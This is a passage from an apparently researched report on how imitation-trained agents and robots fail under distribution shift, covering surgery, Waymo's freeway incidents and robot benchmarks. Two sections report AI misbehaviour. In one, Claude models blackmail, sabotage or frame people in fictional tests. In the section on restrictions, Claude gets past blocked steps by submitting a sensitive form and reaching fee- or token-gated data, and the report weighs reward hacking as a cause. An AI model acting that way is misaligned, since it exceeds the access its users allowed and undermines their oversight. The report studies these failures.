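When the researchers included the large student's own half of each run in the training target, its score dropped to 31.8%, which wiped out nearly all the benefit. Repetition was another problem. In some runs, the agent solved the bug but read files over and over or issued the same command three times in a row. Removing about 45 such runs, under 4% of the total, raised the score from 36.4% to 40.0%. A test of the final result cannot detect bad habits that did no harm in that run, and a student trained to imitate the run learns them too.

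Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far students stray from their demonstrator. They converted the history of each run into a list of numbers representing its content, then compared the students' lists with the expert's at each turn on ten bugs. The distance between them dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, then rose more slowly. Separate groups of the expert's own runs stayed close to each other throughout, so longer histories alone don't explain the growing distance.

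Self-induced shift would produce this pattern, which appeared in students trained on the expert's demonstrations. The pattern doesn't show that the distance caused their failures, since a student can solve a bug by an unusual route. A more direct test is whether corrections help more when the expert takes over later, after the student has strayed further. Students trained on early, middle and late takeovers fixed 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of bugs. The order fits the theory, but the highest and lowest rates differ by only eight bugs.

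Corrections did little for agents that got stuck. Among the student's failed runs that produced no fix, 58% ended in a loop before training and 54% after training on the best mixture.

### How an error in the record leads to more errors

If an agent's error rate stays constant, it is easy to work out how long a task it can complete. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before. The chance of $H$ correct steps in a row is $p^H$, which falls to one half when

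$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ this gives 69 steps, and with $p = 0.999$ it gives 693.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists common words with a number for each. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15, so its accuracy must have fallen as the runs went on.

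The decline might come from the longer prompt or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers, making some of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. To avoid counting old mistakes again, they marked an answer correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. The more errors they put into the history, the less accurate the model became. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they too became less accurate when it did.

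A similar sequence begins when a needle policy stops three millimetres short. The jaws are in the wrong position, so the next image looks unfamiliar and the robot makes further errors. The software agent's error is in its own record, a list of words and totals that can look ordinary even though some are wrong. The agent then goes wrong partly because it imitates its own mistakes. According to Sinha and colleagues, accuracy falls because the model predicts the likeliest continuation of the text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

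Removing the earlier turns from the agent's input reduced the effect. The needle policy has no such record to remove, so a person or another system has to move the jaws back. A coding agent can have both problems at once, with a misleading record and a broken file.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were an exception. The Qwen3 models in this mode stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The training may make a model aim for success instead of a likely continuation, or the model may work out each turn afresh because its earlier reasoning is no longer in the input. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so it can't establish that reinforcement learning itself caused the difference.

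An error can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode off, a ledger of 400 records to process and number. Without interference, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one of the model's earlier numbers. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each message included a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. The model could still count, but its only source for the true count was its own last answer. Inserting irrelevant text before each record also made the count go wrong in all 20 runs, but had much less effect on how the model handled the records.

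In realistic work, an early error might be a wrong customer ID or a filter missing from a database query. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how later steps reuse such results as though they were correct, so the final answer is internally consistent but wrong. It is less clear how often agents recover. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined ordinary runs by Qwen3-8B and found errors in 79% of them on one benchmark and 96% on another, with limited recovery. It proposes adding examples of recovery to reinforcement learning, much as surgical researchers add recovery demonstrations to behavior cloning.

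*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes in software and computer-use tasks and concluded that agents rarely catch and undo the first one. But the mistakes came from failed runs. Runs in which an agent caught its first mistake would have succeeded more often, so the sample underrepresents them.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Practice helps agents with their own errors, but it doesn't determine which goal they learn. In the best-known demonstration, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues used only reinforcement learning to train an agent on a video game in which it had to collect a coin. The coin was always at the same end of the level. When they moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the usual place, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The agent still avoided obstacles as skilfully as before,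 so it had kept its ability but was using it to pursue a different goal.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes two further examples. In one, an agent needed keys to open chests, and its training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was always sensible. In levels with more keys than chests, it still collected every key. In the other, the language model Gopher had learned to work out sums by asking the user for any missing values. When no values were missing, it still asked an unnecessary question.

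Shah and colleagues (2022) describe the case closest to surgical imitation. Their agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it could see an expert partner doing this, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, although it could observe the penalties. Following the partner and visiting the spheres in the right order had been the same behaviour as long as the partner was competent. A surgical policy doesn't watch a partner while it works, but its training has the same ambiguity, because behaviour cloning doesn't distinguish what the surgeons did from what was good for the patient.

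*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this failure and shows that ambiguous training can produce it, but does not show how often this happens.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores game agents on both the real goal and the suspected wrong one, to distinguish this failure from a loss of skill. In its version of the key game, an agent can reach at most three chests, so any agent carrying more than three keys has collected some it cannot use. Agents that did badly on the real goal did well on the wrong one, so a lack of skill does not explain their failure. The same method would suit the cutting tests with swapped tubes.

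### Demonstrating the reasons for an action

The goals that might fit a language-model agent's training are much harder to list. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic instead tested the company's Claude models in fictional scenarios where the agent has a strong goal and discovers an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging a rival's research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

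The researchers attributed this mainly to a gap in the training examples. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its examples of harmless behaviour were ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. The researchers suggest that, in a scenario with tools, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AI characters behave in dramatic stories. On this account, the model failed on a case the demonstrations did not cover, which is only loosely an example of goal misgeneralisation.

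The obvious fix was to demonstrate good behaviour in scenarios like those in the test.

| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning spelled out | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
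| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the first set left about two-thirds of the misbehaviour, even though every example showed the model behaving well in a situation much like the test. Examples in which the model also explained its values reduced misbehaviour far more. In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed what to do, yet these examples worked as well as the largest set and used one twenty-eighth as much text.

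The more important results came from separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misconduct. Training on scenarios like the first test did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, although it had made the problem look nearly solved on that test. The model trained on advice did best in the audits.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. The test scores support this, because the second and third rows of the table show similar scenarios with the same good choices and differ mainly in the explanation. The audit results are less clear. The larger set of test-like scenarios apparently included explanations too, yet its benefit did not carry over to the audit, so the variety of the advice examples may have mattered as much as their reasoning. The quality of the advice also mattered. The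 researchers had Claude rewrite each draft to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

The researchers also report that using the same scenarios in reinforcement learning had similar effects. This weakens the contrast Chu and colleagues drew between the two methods, since the content of the examples seems to have mattered more here than how the model learned from them. All these results come from one company's audits of its own models.

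Recording surgeons' reasons might help a policy handle unusual anatomy. However, the shopping agents that learned from reasons written without knowledge of the results got worse, so adding guessed explanations to old recordings could do harm.

### Tasks that nobody demonstrated

Broad pretraining is the best argument against expecting software agents to fail at every task missing from their demonstrations. The manuals, forum posts and program code in an agent's pretraining data can cover tasks that its demonstrations don't.

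Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested leading language models in November 2026 by having them control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra made no mistakes when playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting parts onto a cart from a conveyor.

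No surgical policy in the bench tests learned a task from so little practice and then performed it in a different room. But the models had practised and been through large-scale reinforcement learning, so their success does not show that cloning alone would generalise this well. They also failed consistently with soft, slippery and awkward objects, which are common in surgery too. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack, and no model put any laundry into the washing machine.

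Results also depend on how the model connects to the robot. In Anthropic's tests, language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. The language model chose what to do, and the controller carried out the movements.

A simulated contest in October 2026 showed the same division of strengths. According to the Chinese news report *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* (华尔街见闻), four leading language models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and at spatial understanding. All four lost to a specialised policy at general handling, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles. Noisy or partly blocked camera images lowered every model's score.

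The contest also showed why deleting an agent's history does not always reduce its errors. One model put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had its history, but in only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed placement. An agent's history can lead it into errors, but it also records what the agent has already tried.

Language models are quickly getting better at controlling robots. By November 2026 they held the top two places in an index of robot-control systems, ahead of every specialised design, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground, which evaluates such systems, adds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, notes that language models are also slow between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which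 matters most where safety is at stake. In one set of trials from the October contest, a task took more than half an hour on average, whereas the policy in the live rabbits spent less than 35 seconds on each appendix.

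## What deployed systems show

As of December 2026, no surgical controller trained by imitation appears to be in routine clinical use, so evidence from deployment is indirect. It comes from driverless cars, language-model agents that work on real websites, and software that advises surgeons without moving an instrument. These systems encounter situations that no experimenter chose. But the public record often doesn't show how developers trained them, how many unfamiliar cases they met, or how many failures went unreported.

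### Recognising the stage of an operation

Some surgical software identifies the current phase of an operation from endoscope video. *Comparative Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Surgical Workflow and Skill Analysis* (2021) describes a contest on HeiChole, a set of videos of gallbladder removals from three hospitals. The best team reached an F1 score of 65%. A model gets a high F1 score only if it finds most instances of each phase and rarely applies a label wrongly. On Cholec80, an older set of videos of the same operation, an earlier model had reached an average precision of 91%.

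The two figures come from different models, videos and measures, so they don't show that new hospitals caused a 26-point drop. The paper attributes the difference to the order of phases, which was rigid in the Cholec80 operations but not in the HeiChole operations. Patients at one of the three hospitals, in Heidelberg, also tended to be more complicated cases, and their operations varied more. The difficulty may therefore come more from the patients than from the hospitals' cameras or lighting. Measuring the effect of the hospital would require testing one model at its own hospital and then elsewhere, on operations of similar difficulty. *Challenges in multi-centric generalization* (Lavanchy, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) examines the same problem for gastric bypass.

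The order of phases matters for robots too. A model can score well on routine operations by learning which phase usually comes next, as the phase predictor in the rabbit trials was built to do, but a surgeon who has to go back a step breaks that pattern. The HeiChole paper points out that difficult operations vary most and are the ones where surgeons could most use help. An average over all operations therefore tends to overstate how well such software works in the difficult ones.

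A wrong phase label is a perception error, and it harms a patient only if a person or machine acts on it. These results therefore don't measure how well a robot would move the instruments.

### Incident reports from operating rooms

The closest evidence about harm to patients also concerns perception. TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, helps surgeons plan and gives them feedback as they operate. It had been on the market for three years, with eight reported malfunctions, when its maker added AI. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of a Reuters investigation, later reports cover at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including leaks of the fluid that surrounds the brain.

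That increase is hard to interpret without the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi about 12 times as much after the change, the rate per operation would have stayed the same. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report events they wouldn't have reported before, while other events never reach the regulator.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* notes that reports to the FDA may be incomplete and aren't meant to establish causes. Two patients who had strokes sued in Texas, alleging that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, replied that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) reports that one of the lawsuits also alleges the original maker aimed for only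 80% accuracy.

A surgeon moved the instruments, so the allegations about TruDi, if correct, would be a warning about supervision rather than evidence of a control error. Surgeon oversight, which people often suggest as a way to catch a robot's mistakes, is less likely to work when the surgeon relies on the same faulty picture as the robot.

Broader counts of medical devices that use AI are even less specific. Modern Diplomacy gives at least 1,401 reports on such devices from 2021 to October 2025. Reuters also cites a study that linked 60 of these devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation. Early recalls suggest that testing before approval missed some problems. But a recall can concern hardware or labelling as well as a model, and the totals don't separate failures on patients unlike those in the training data from failures on ordinary patients.

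### How much of Waymo's driver is imitation

Driverless cars are physical systems deployed on a much larger scale. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several US cities. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that the company once relied heavily on recordings of people driving, though its cars have since driven far more miles by themselves. That early reliance resembles how a surgical policy starts from surgeons' demonstrations. The post gives no figure for how much of the current training is imitation.

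Waymo describes two other kinds of training. One is reinforcement learning in a simulator. In the other, a second model, called the Critic, flags poor driving on the road, and Waymo generates a better alternative for each event and adds it to the training data. This resembles on-policy correction, but Waymo can collect new examples from a whole fleet every day, whereas surgical researchers usually need an expert to label each one.

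Waymo's cars also have safeguards that the surgical policies in bench tests lacked. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) describes lidar, a laser sensor that measures three-dimensional shape to within millimetres, whereas many of the needle and thread policies failed because they misjudged depth. The cars carry detailed maps, and a separate validation layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. In rare scenes, a vision-language model supplies hints. For example, it can prompt the car to take another route when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane beside it is physically clear. Waymo says such models are too slow to control the car directly.

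The driving record therefore comes from a system that combines cloning with other training and many safeguards. If such a system still fails in unusual situations, there is little reason to expect a policy trained only by cloning to do better. Success is much weaker evidence about cloning, because the other training or the safeguards may explain it.

### Closed freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to a recall filing with the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo stopped freeway rides in May. By the time it recalled about 4,000 cars, there had been 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). Waymo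 began to reopen freeway routes on 29 July (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing repeated incursions that earlier fixes had not stopped. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. It said nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no car hit anything, and called the episodes largely isolated.

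According to NHTSA's filing, the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the closure signs, so those were perception errors. The cars evidently kept driving competently where they should not have been. The traffic break is harder to classify because the car may have failed to detect the patrol cars' signals, or may have detected them and passed anyway. A validation layer can enforce a closure only if some part of the system has detected it, so one missed sign may cause both the driver and the validation layer to fail.

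Attributing these events to distribution shift is partly guesswork. A freeway that is open on the map but closed that night is a plausible example of external shift, and the April incidents came within six months of the public launch. But construction in general was familiar. In May, Waymo said that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. By November, the company had also spent months working on freeway closures specifically. The later incidents may have happened because the fix covered too few kinds of closure, or because the system still made mistakes on kinds it had practised. Determining which would require Waymo's training data.

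The failure rate is also unknown. At 10,000 passes a day, 13 incidents in a month would be about one in 23,000, but most of those passes were probably through ordinary roadworks with a lane still open. If the cars met only 50 fully closed ramps that month, they would have failed at about a quarter of them.

Five of the first six incidents happened on the same day, and three cars entered the Burlingame closure together. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a scene that causes an error in one is likely to cause it in the next. Human drivers differ more, and one driver's mistake may warn those behind. If many hospitals used the same surgical policy, an anatomical variant that it misidentified in one patient would probably lead to the same error in others, though each hospital might see only one case.

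### A good average with a bad exception

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Waymo puts the reduction at 82%, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

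This record is compatible with poor performance on closed freeways. Let $r_0$ be the crash rate in ordinary driving, $r_1$ the rate in some rare situation, and $q$ the share of miles driven in that situation. The overall rate is

$$R = (1-q)\,r_0 + q\,r_1.$$

If one mile in 100,000 were inside a closed work zone and a crash were 100 times as likely there, the overall crash rate would rise by only 0.1%, which is less than one extra crash among Waymo's 185. A crash count also leaves out cars that enter a closure and hit nothing. Most of the miles were probably on city streets, because freeway rides had been open to the public for only a few months.

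If a surgical robot caused complications in 2% of ordinary patients and in 50% of the 1% who have a certain variant, its overall rate would be about 2.5%. A surgeon might have a rate of 4% in everyone. A hospital comparing the averages would prefer the robot, even though a patient known to have the variant would be much safer with the surgeon.

California responded by restricting where the cars may drive. This restriction works because a car's software can identify a freeway from the map before the trip starts. A regulator could similarly limit a surgical robot to patients with ordinary anatomy, but in some patients the surgeon would discover unusual anatomy only after the operation had begun.

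Waymo's post on lessons from 200 million miles also argues that human supervisors can hide failures, because they may unconsciously smooth over situations that full autonomy would reveal. In early clinical use of a shared-autonomy robot, surgeons would probably make many small corrections, like the nudges to the thread in the suture-following test. Unless someone records these corrections, the robot will look more reliable than it is.

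### Agents that work around a restriction

In the best-documented recent incidents, software agents were skilled enough but did something they should not have done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites and servers in ways its developers had not intended. For example, it submitted a sensitive form and accessed data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

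In most cases, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this persistence, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026).

Claude solved the immediate problem, so it acted capably but chose a poor action. An agent that had lost its skill would have sent malformed requests or repeated a failed command. Whether distribution shift caused the poor choice depends on what happened in training.

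If nearly every training task could be finished by permitted means, the goals "finish the task" and "finish the task within the limits" would have earned the same reward. They would first lead to different behaviour when a page was blocked. The behaviour would then be goal misgeneralisation, which is a failure under distribution shift.

If training did include blocked tasks and the grader checked only the final result, workarounds would have earned reward. The agent would then be repeating in deployment what it had practised, which would be reward hacking rather than a failure caused by distribution shift.

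Vague instructions may also have contributed. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks some failures might not have happened if the tasks had specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic also accepts that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so clearer tests would not solve the problem in ordinary use. Alternatively, the agent may be treating a real website as part of a test. This is probably not the full explanation, because Anthropic found that clearer signs of a real setting did not stop the model in a more serious set of incidents.

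Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Claude works around one restriction in ten or one in 100,000, or whether it does so more often on unfamiliar tasks. Most of the cases came from evaluations rather than customers' work. Claude, like other leading agents, is also not trained by imitation alone.

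Anthropic is extending its review to the reinforcement learning environments in which Claude has internet access. If the review finds similar workarounds there that earned reward, the explanation based on distribution shift would be much weaker.

Anthropic found most of these cases by searching transcripts, in a review that began in July 2026. An agent that gets past a restriction often delivers the result its user wanted, so a check of the result would record a success. Surgical incident reports usually start when someone notices that something has gone wrong, so they might never include a robot that took an unsafe path to a good result.

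## Simulated stress tests and monitors for unfamiliar cases

Waymo and Anthropic discovered many of their systems' failures after the systems had acted in the real world. To find failures sooner, a surgical team can change the scene in a simulator before any operation and count how often the policy fails, or run a monitor that raises an alarm when something looks wrong during the operation. Simulated tests have exposed serious weaknesses in policies with near-perfect scores. Monitors can catch failures that show up clearly on a close camera, but there is little reason to expect them to detect a smooth movement towards the wrong tube.

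### Changing one thing at a time

LIBERO is a popular set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many robot policies succeed at these tasks in more than 90% of attempts. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models on altered versions of the tasks, changing one of seven factors at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the models.

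| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
| Wording of instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
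| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |

All four models performed worst when the camera's position or the arm's starting pose changed. Both changes alter the relationship between what the camera shows and how the arm has to move, while a new background does not. Surgical staff reposition the endoscope and the robot's arms for every operation, so these would be the most common changes for a surgical policy.

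The wrist camera seems to help a lot when the external camera moves. But Fei and colleagues moved only the external camera, so the wrist view stayed as close to the training data as before. A surgical policy that uses only the endoscope would have no such second view.

Newer models do better. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes one that succeeds in 69.7% of trials after a camera change and 66.0% after a change of starting pose. It predicts movements relative to a frame of reference derived from the scene, an idea related to the relative movements that helped the suturing policies. *RoboSeed* (October 2026) reported a model that scored 96.75% on the standard tasks and 80.03% across 10,030 altered ones, without extra training. Its failure rate rose about sixfold, from 3% to 20%.

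### How a policy can pass by memorising positions

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the standard LIBERO test uses the same tasks, objects and instructions as the training data. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts that are hard to see. Suppose a can always stands within 1 cm of the same spot, and the gripper catches anything within 2 cm of where it closes. A policy that goes to that spot without looking for the can will succeed every time. Its training error will also be low, because the demonstrators' hands went to nearly the same place.

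Zhou and colleagues found behaviour that fits this explanation. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they put a can of soup there instead, it picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed its movements. When they moved objects by measured distances, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ failed completely beyond 0.2 simulator units, and $\pi_{0.5}$ lasted until about 0.4.

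Fei and colleagues found that adding extra objects barely affected the performance of several models, but moving the target reduced it a lot. When they changed the requested object, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

That is goal misgeneralisation, because the robot moves competently towards the wrong object. Grasping at air can have the same cause, though it looks more like clumsiness. A policy that has learned "go to this spot" instead of "go to this object" will aim accurately at an empty place when the object has moved.

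*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor to *LIBERO-PRO*, cautions that such behaviour does not prove memorisation. A policy might look for the object but misjudge its position because the scene is unfamiliar. Its errors should then scatter, but Zhou and colleagues saw the arm return to the old location, which favours memorisation.

The same test would be useful for the gallbladder robot because its training organs were all laid out in much the same way. Moving an organ by measured distances and recording where the clip applier goes would show how much the robot relies on the usual position.

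### Changes during a task, and two changes at once

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests 17 policies on eight tasks, with 22 kinds of change made before a run and 20 made during it, such as moving an object as the gripper approaches. Without changes, the policies succeeded in 64% to 98% of trials. Changes made before a run lowered their average success by 25 to 42 percentage points, and changes made during a run lowered it by 17 to 33 points.

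The standard score was a poor predictor of which policy would perform best when conditions changed during a task. The policy FastWAM scored 97.8% on the unaltered tasks and $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 93.3%, but with changes during the task, $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 73.8% and FastWAM 70.1%. Looking at the scene more often did not reliably improve success either. Across five policies and five kinds of disturbance, average success was 21.6% when the robot carried out each full chunk of movements before looking again, 24.1% when it carried out half, and 19.2% when it carried out one-eighth.

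Some pairs of changes sharply reduced success. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.6% of trials under one change and 94.2% under another. If the two caused failures independently, it would succeed in about 66% of trials with both, but it succeeded in only 12.5%. The benchmark's conclusion is that a policy that copes with changes one at a time may not cope with them together.

This may be true, but the figures look odd. The other four policies in that comparison scored between 9% and 13%, although they differ greatly in design. A policy that always succeeded at one of the eight tasks and always failed at the other seven would score 12.5%. Combining the changes may have made most of the tasks impossible. Reviewers had checked 1,648 altered tasks for feasibility, but that check probably covered only single changes, because applying 42 changes one at a time to 40 tasks gives a similar number, 1,680.

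Extra training can fix some of these weaknesses. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on altered versions of eight other tasks, then tested it under the same kinds of change. The model's average success rate rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of that gain came from learning to go around obstacles, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. After camera changes, the model still succeeded in only 20.8% of trials. This training therefore helps with some kinds of change much more than others, and developers can use it only for changes they anticipate.

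### A simulated benchmark for surgery

Sun, He and colleagues (2026) built eight surgical tasks in the SurRoL simulator for *SurgVLA-Bench*. The first three contain a single target. The next three add similar-looking objects or several possible targets, and the last two require the robot to carry something to a set place. The researchers collected more than 800 recordings of preset movements, trained four vision-language-action models on them, and ran 50 trials per task. The table gives success rates in percent.

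| Task | OpenVLA | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_{0.5}$ | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up gauze | 36 | 76 | 78 | 0 |
| Pick up needle | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Cauterise a tissue site | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up gauze among other objects | 8 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Pick up needle among other objects | 2 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Clip the correct part of a vessel | 72 | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Pick up an object and place it | 0 | 56 | 12 | 0 |
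| Place gauze on a bleeding site | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These low scores are weak evidence of how the models would handle unfamiliar cases, because the researchers trained a separate copy of each model for each level of difficulty and tested it on scenes like those in its training data. Learning several tasks at once seems to explain much of the poor performance. SmolVLA never picked up the gauze after training on all three single-target tasks, but succeeded in 82% of trials after training on the gauze task alone.

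Sun and colleagues did test a change of scene in a smaller experiment, where models trained on scenes containing only the target had to pick it up among other objects. With gauze, OpenVLA did much better than the copy trained on crowded scenes, and $\pi_{0.5}$ scored about the same. Both did slightly worse with the needle, but they succeeded with it so rarely that their scores had little room to fall. Replacing "pick up" with "lift" in the instruction lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s score on gauze more than OpenVLA's.

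The simulator also leaves out some of the ways surgery goes wrong. Because its physics engine handles soft objects badly, it attaches an object to the gripper when the gripper's position and movement meet certain conditions. A shallow grip therefore can't slip, although slipping was a common failure when ACT retracted bowel on a physical phantom. A surgical version of *LIBERO-Plus* would vary the endoscope angle, arm positions, tissue and anatomy separately, starting from tasks the policy can already do.

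### Simulators that learn from surgical video

Another kind of simulator learns from recordings instead of using physics programmed by engineers. Nelson and colleagues trained one, Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator, on 32 of the Open-H datasets, covering nine kinds of robot. It takes one image and 12 instrument movements and generates the next 12 video frames. The last frame becomes the starting image for the next 12. When a policy is connected to the simulator, the policy chooses movements from the generated images and the simulator generates the results.

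To measure the video model's accuracy, the researchers replayed the movements from recordings held back from training and compared 72 generated frames, about seven seconds, with the real video. The generated video was less accurate for tissue than for bench scenes, and varied more between attempts. Nelson and colleagues point to changing light, wet reflections, hidden instruments and tissue that deforms. A shortage of tissue recordings alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because operations on patients made up half the training mixture.

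Their measures compare pixels, so a frame with slightly wrong lighting everywhere may score worse than one with the more serious error of showing the needle 3 mm from its true position. The test also uses recorded movements, mostly from successful demonstrations, which seldom include the movements a failing policy would make.

Gamazo Tejero and colleagues ran a more direct test with Cosmos-H-Dreams, a faster simulator for suturing on a pad. They compared six versions of surgical policies in simulation and on a real dVRK, using a trained video classifier to judge the simulated attempts. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.70 across the four tasks combined. The correlation was 0.77 for driving the needle through the pad and 0.67 for picking up the needle, but −0.39 for handing it over and −0.24 for tying a knot. The simulator sometimes generated a false shape for the thread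 where it crossed itself.

With only six policy versions per task, none of those four correlations is reliable. A value of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.97. A high combined correlation is also easier to achieve, because a simulator can score well by reproducing differences in difficulty between tasks. Nelson and colleagues used an earlier and slower simulator, with a combined correlation of 0.76, to narrow down which versions of GR00T-H to try on the real robot. This use was sensible because physical tests followed.

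Finding cases that the training pool lacks is much harder. If the pool contains almost no recordings of jaws closing just short of a needle, the simulator may generate the outcome common in its training data, in which the needle rises with the jaws, and the policy will appear to succeed. The simulator is a poor check on the policy here because both have the same gap in their data. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues reduced this problem for suturing by including failed attempts and unusual situations in the simulator's training data. Doing the same for a torn bile duct would require recordings of torn bile ducts.

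Such a simulator can still be useful for new combinations of familiar things, such as a known task under lighting recorded at another hospital. It could also start from a real image of an unusual patient. The policy's first movements would then respond to a real scene, so they would be informative even if the generated video that followed was wrong. For example, if the policy immediately moved toward the wrong tube, errors in the generated video could not have caused the mistake.

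An engineer can add a crossed artery to a programmed simulator without a recording of one, but must know that the variant exists and how the tissue behaves. Using both a programmed simulator and one trained on recordings would at least avoid relying on a single source of error.

### A replica operating room

Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) describes a third approach, which Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University presented in November 2026. His group builds a three-dimensional digital copy of a real operating room from recordings. Software can then render the room from any position, including the changing viewpoint of a camera on a robot.

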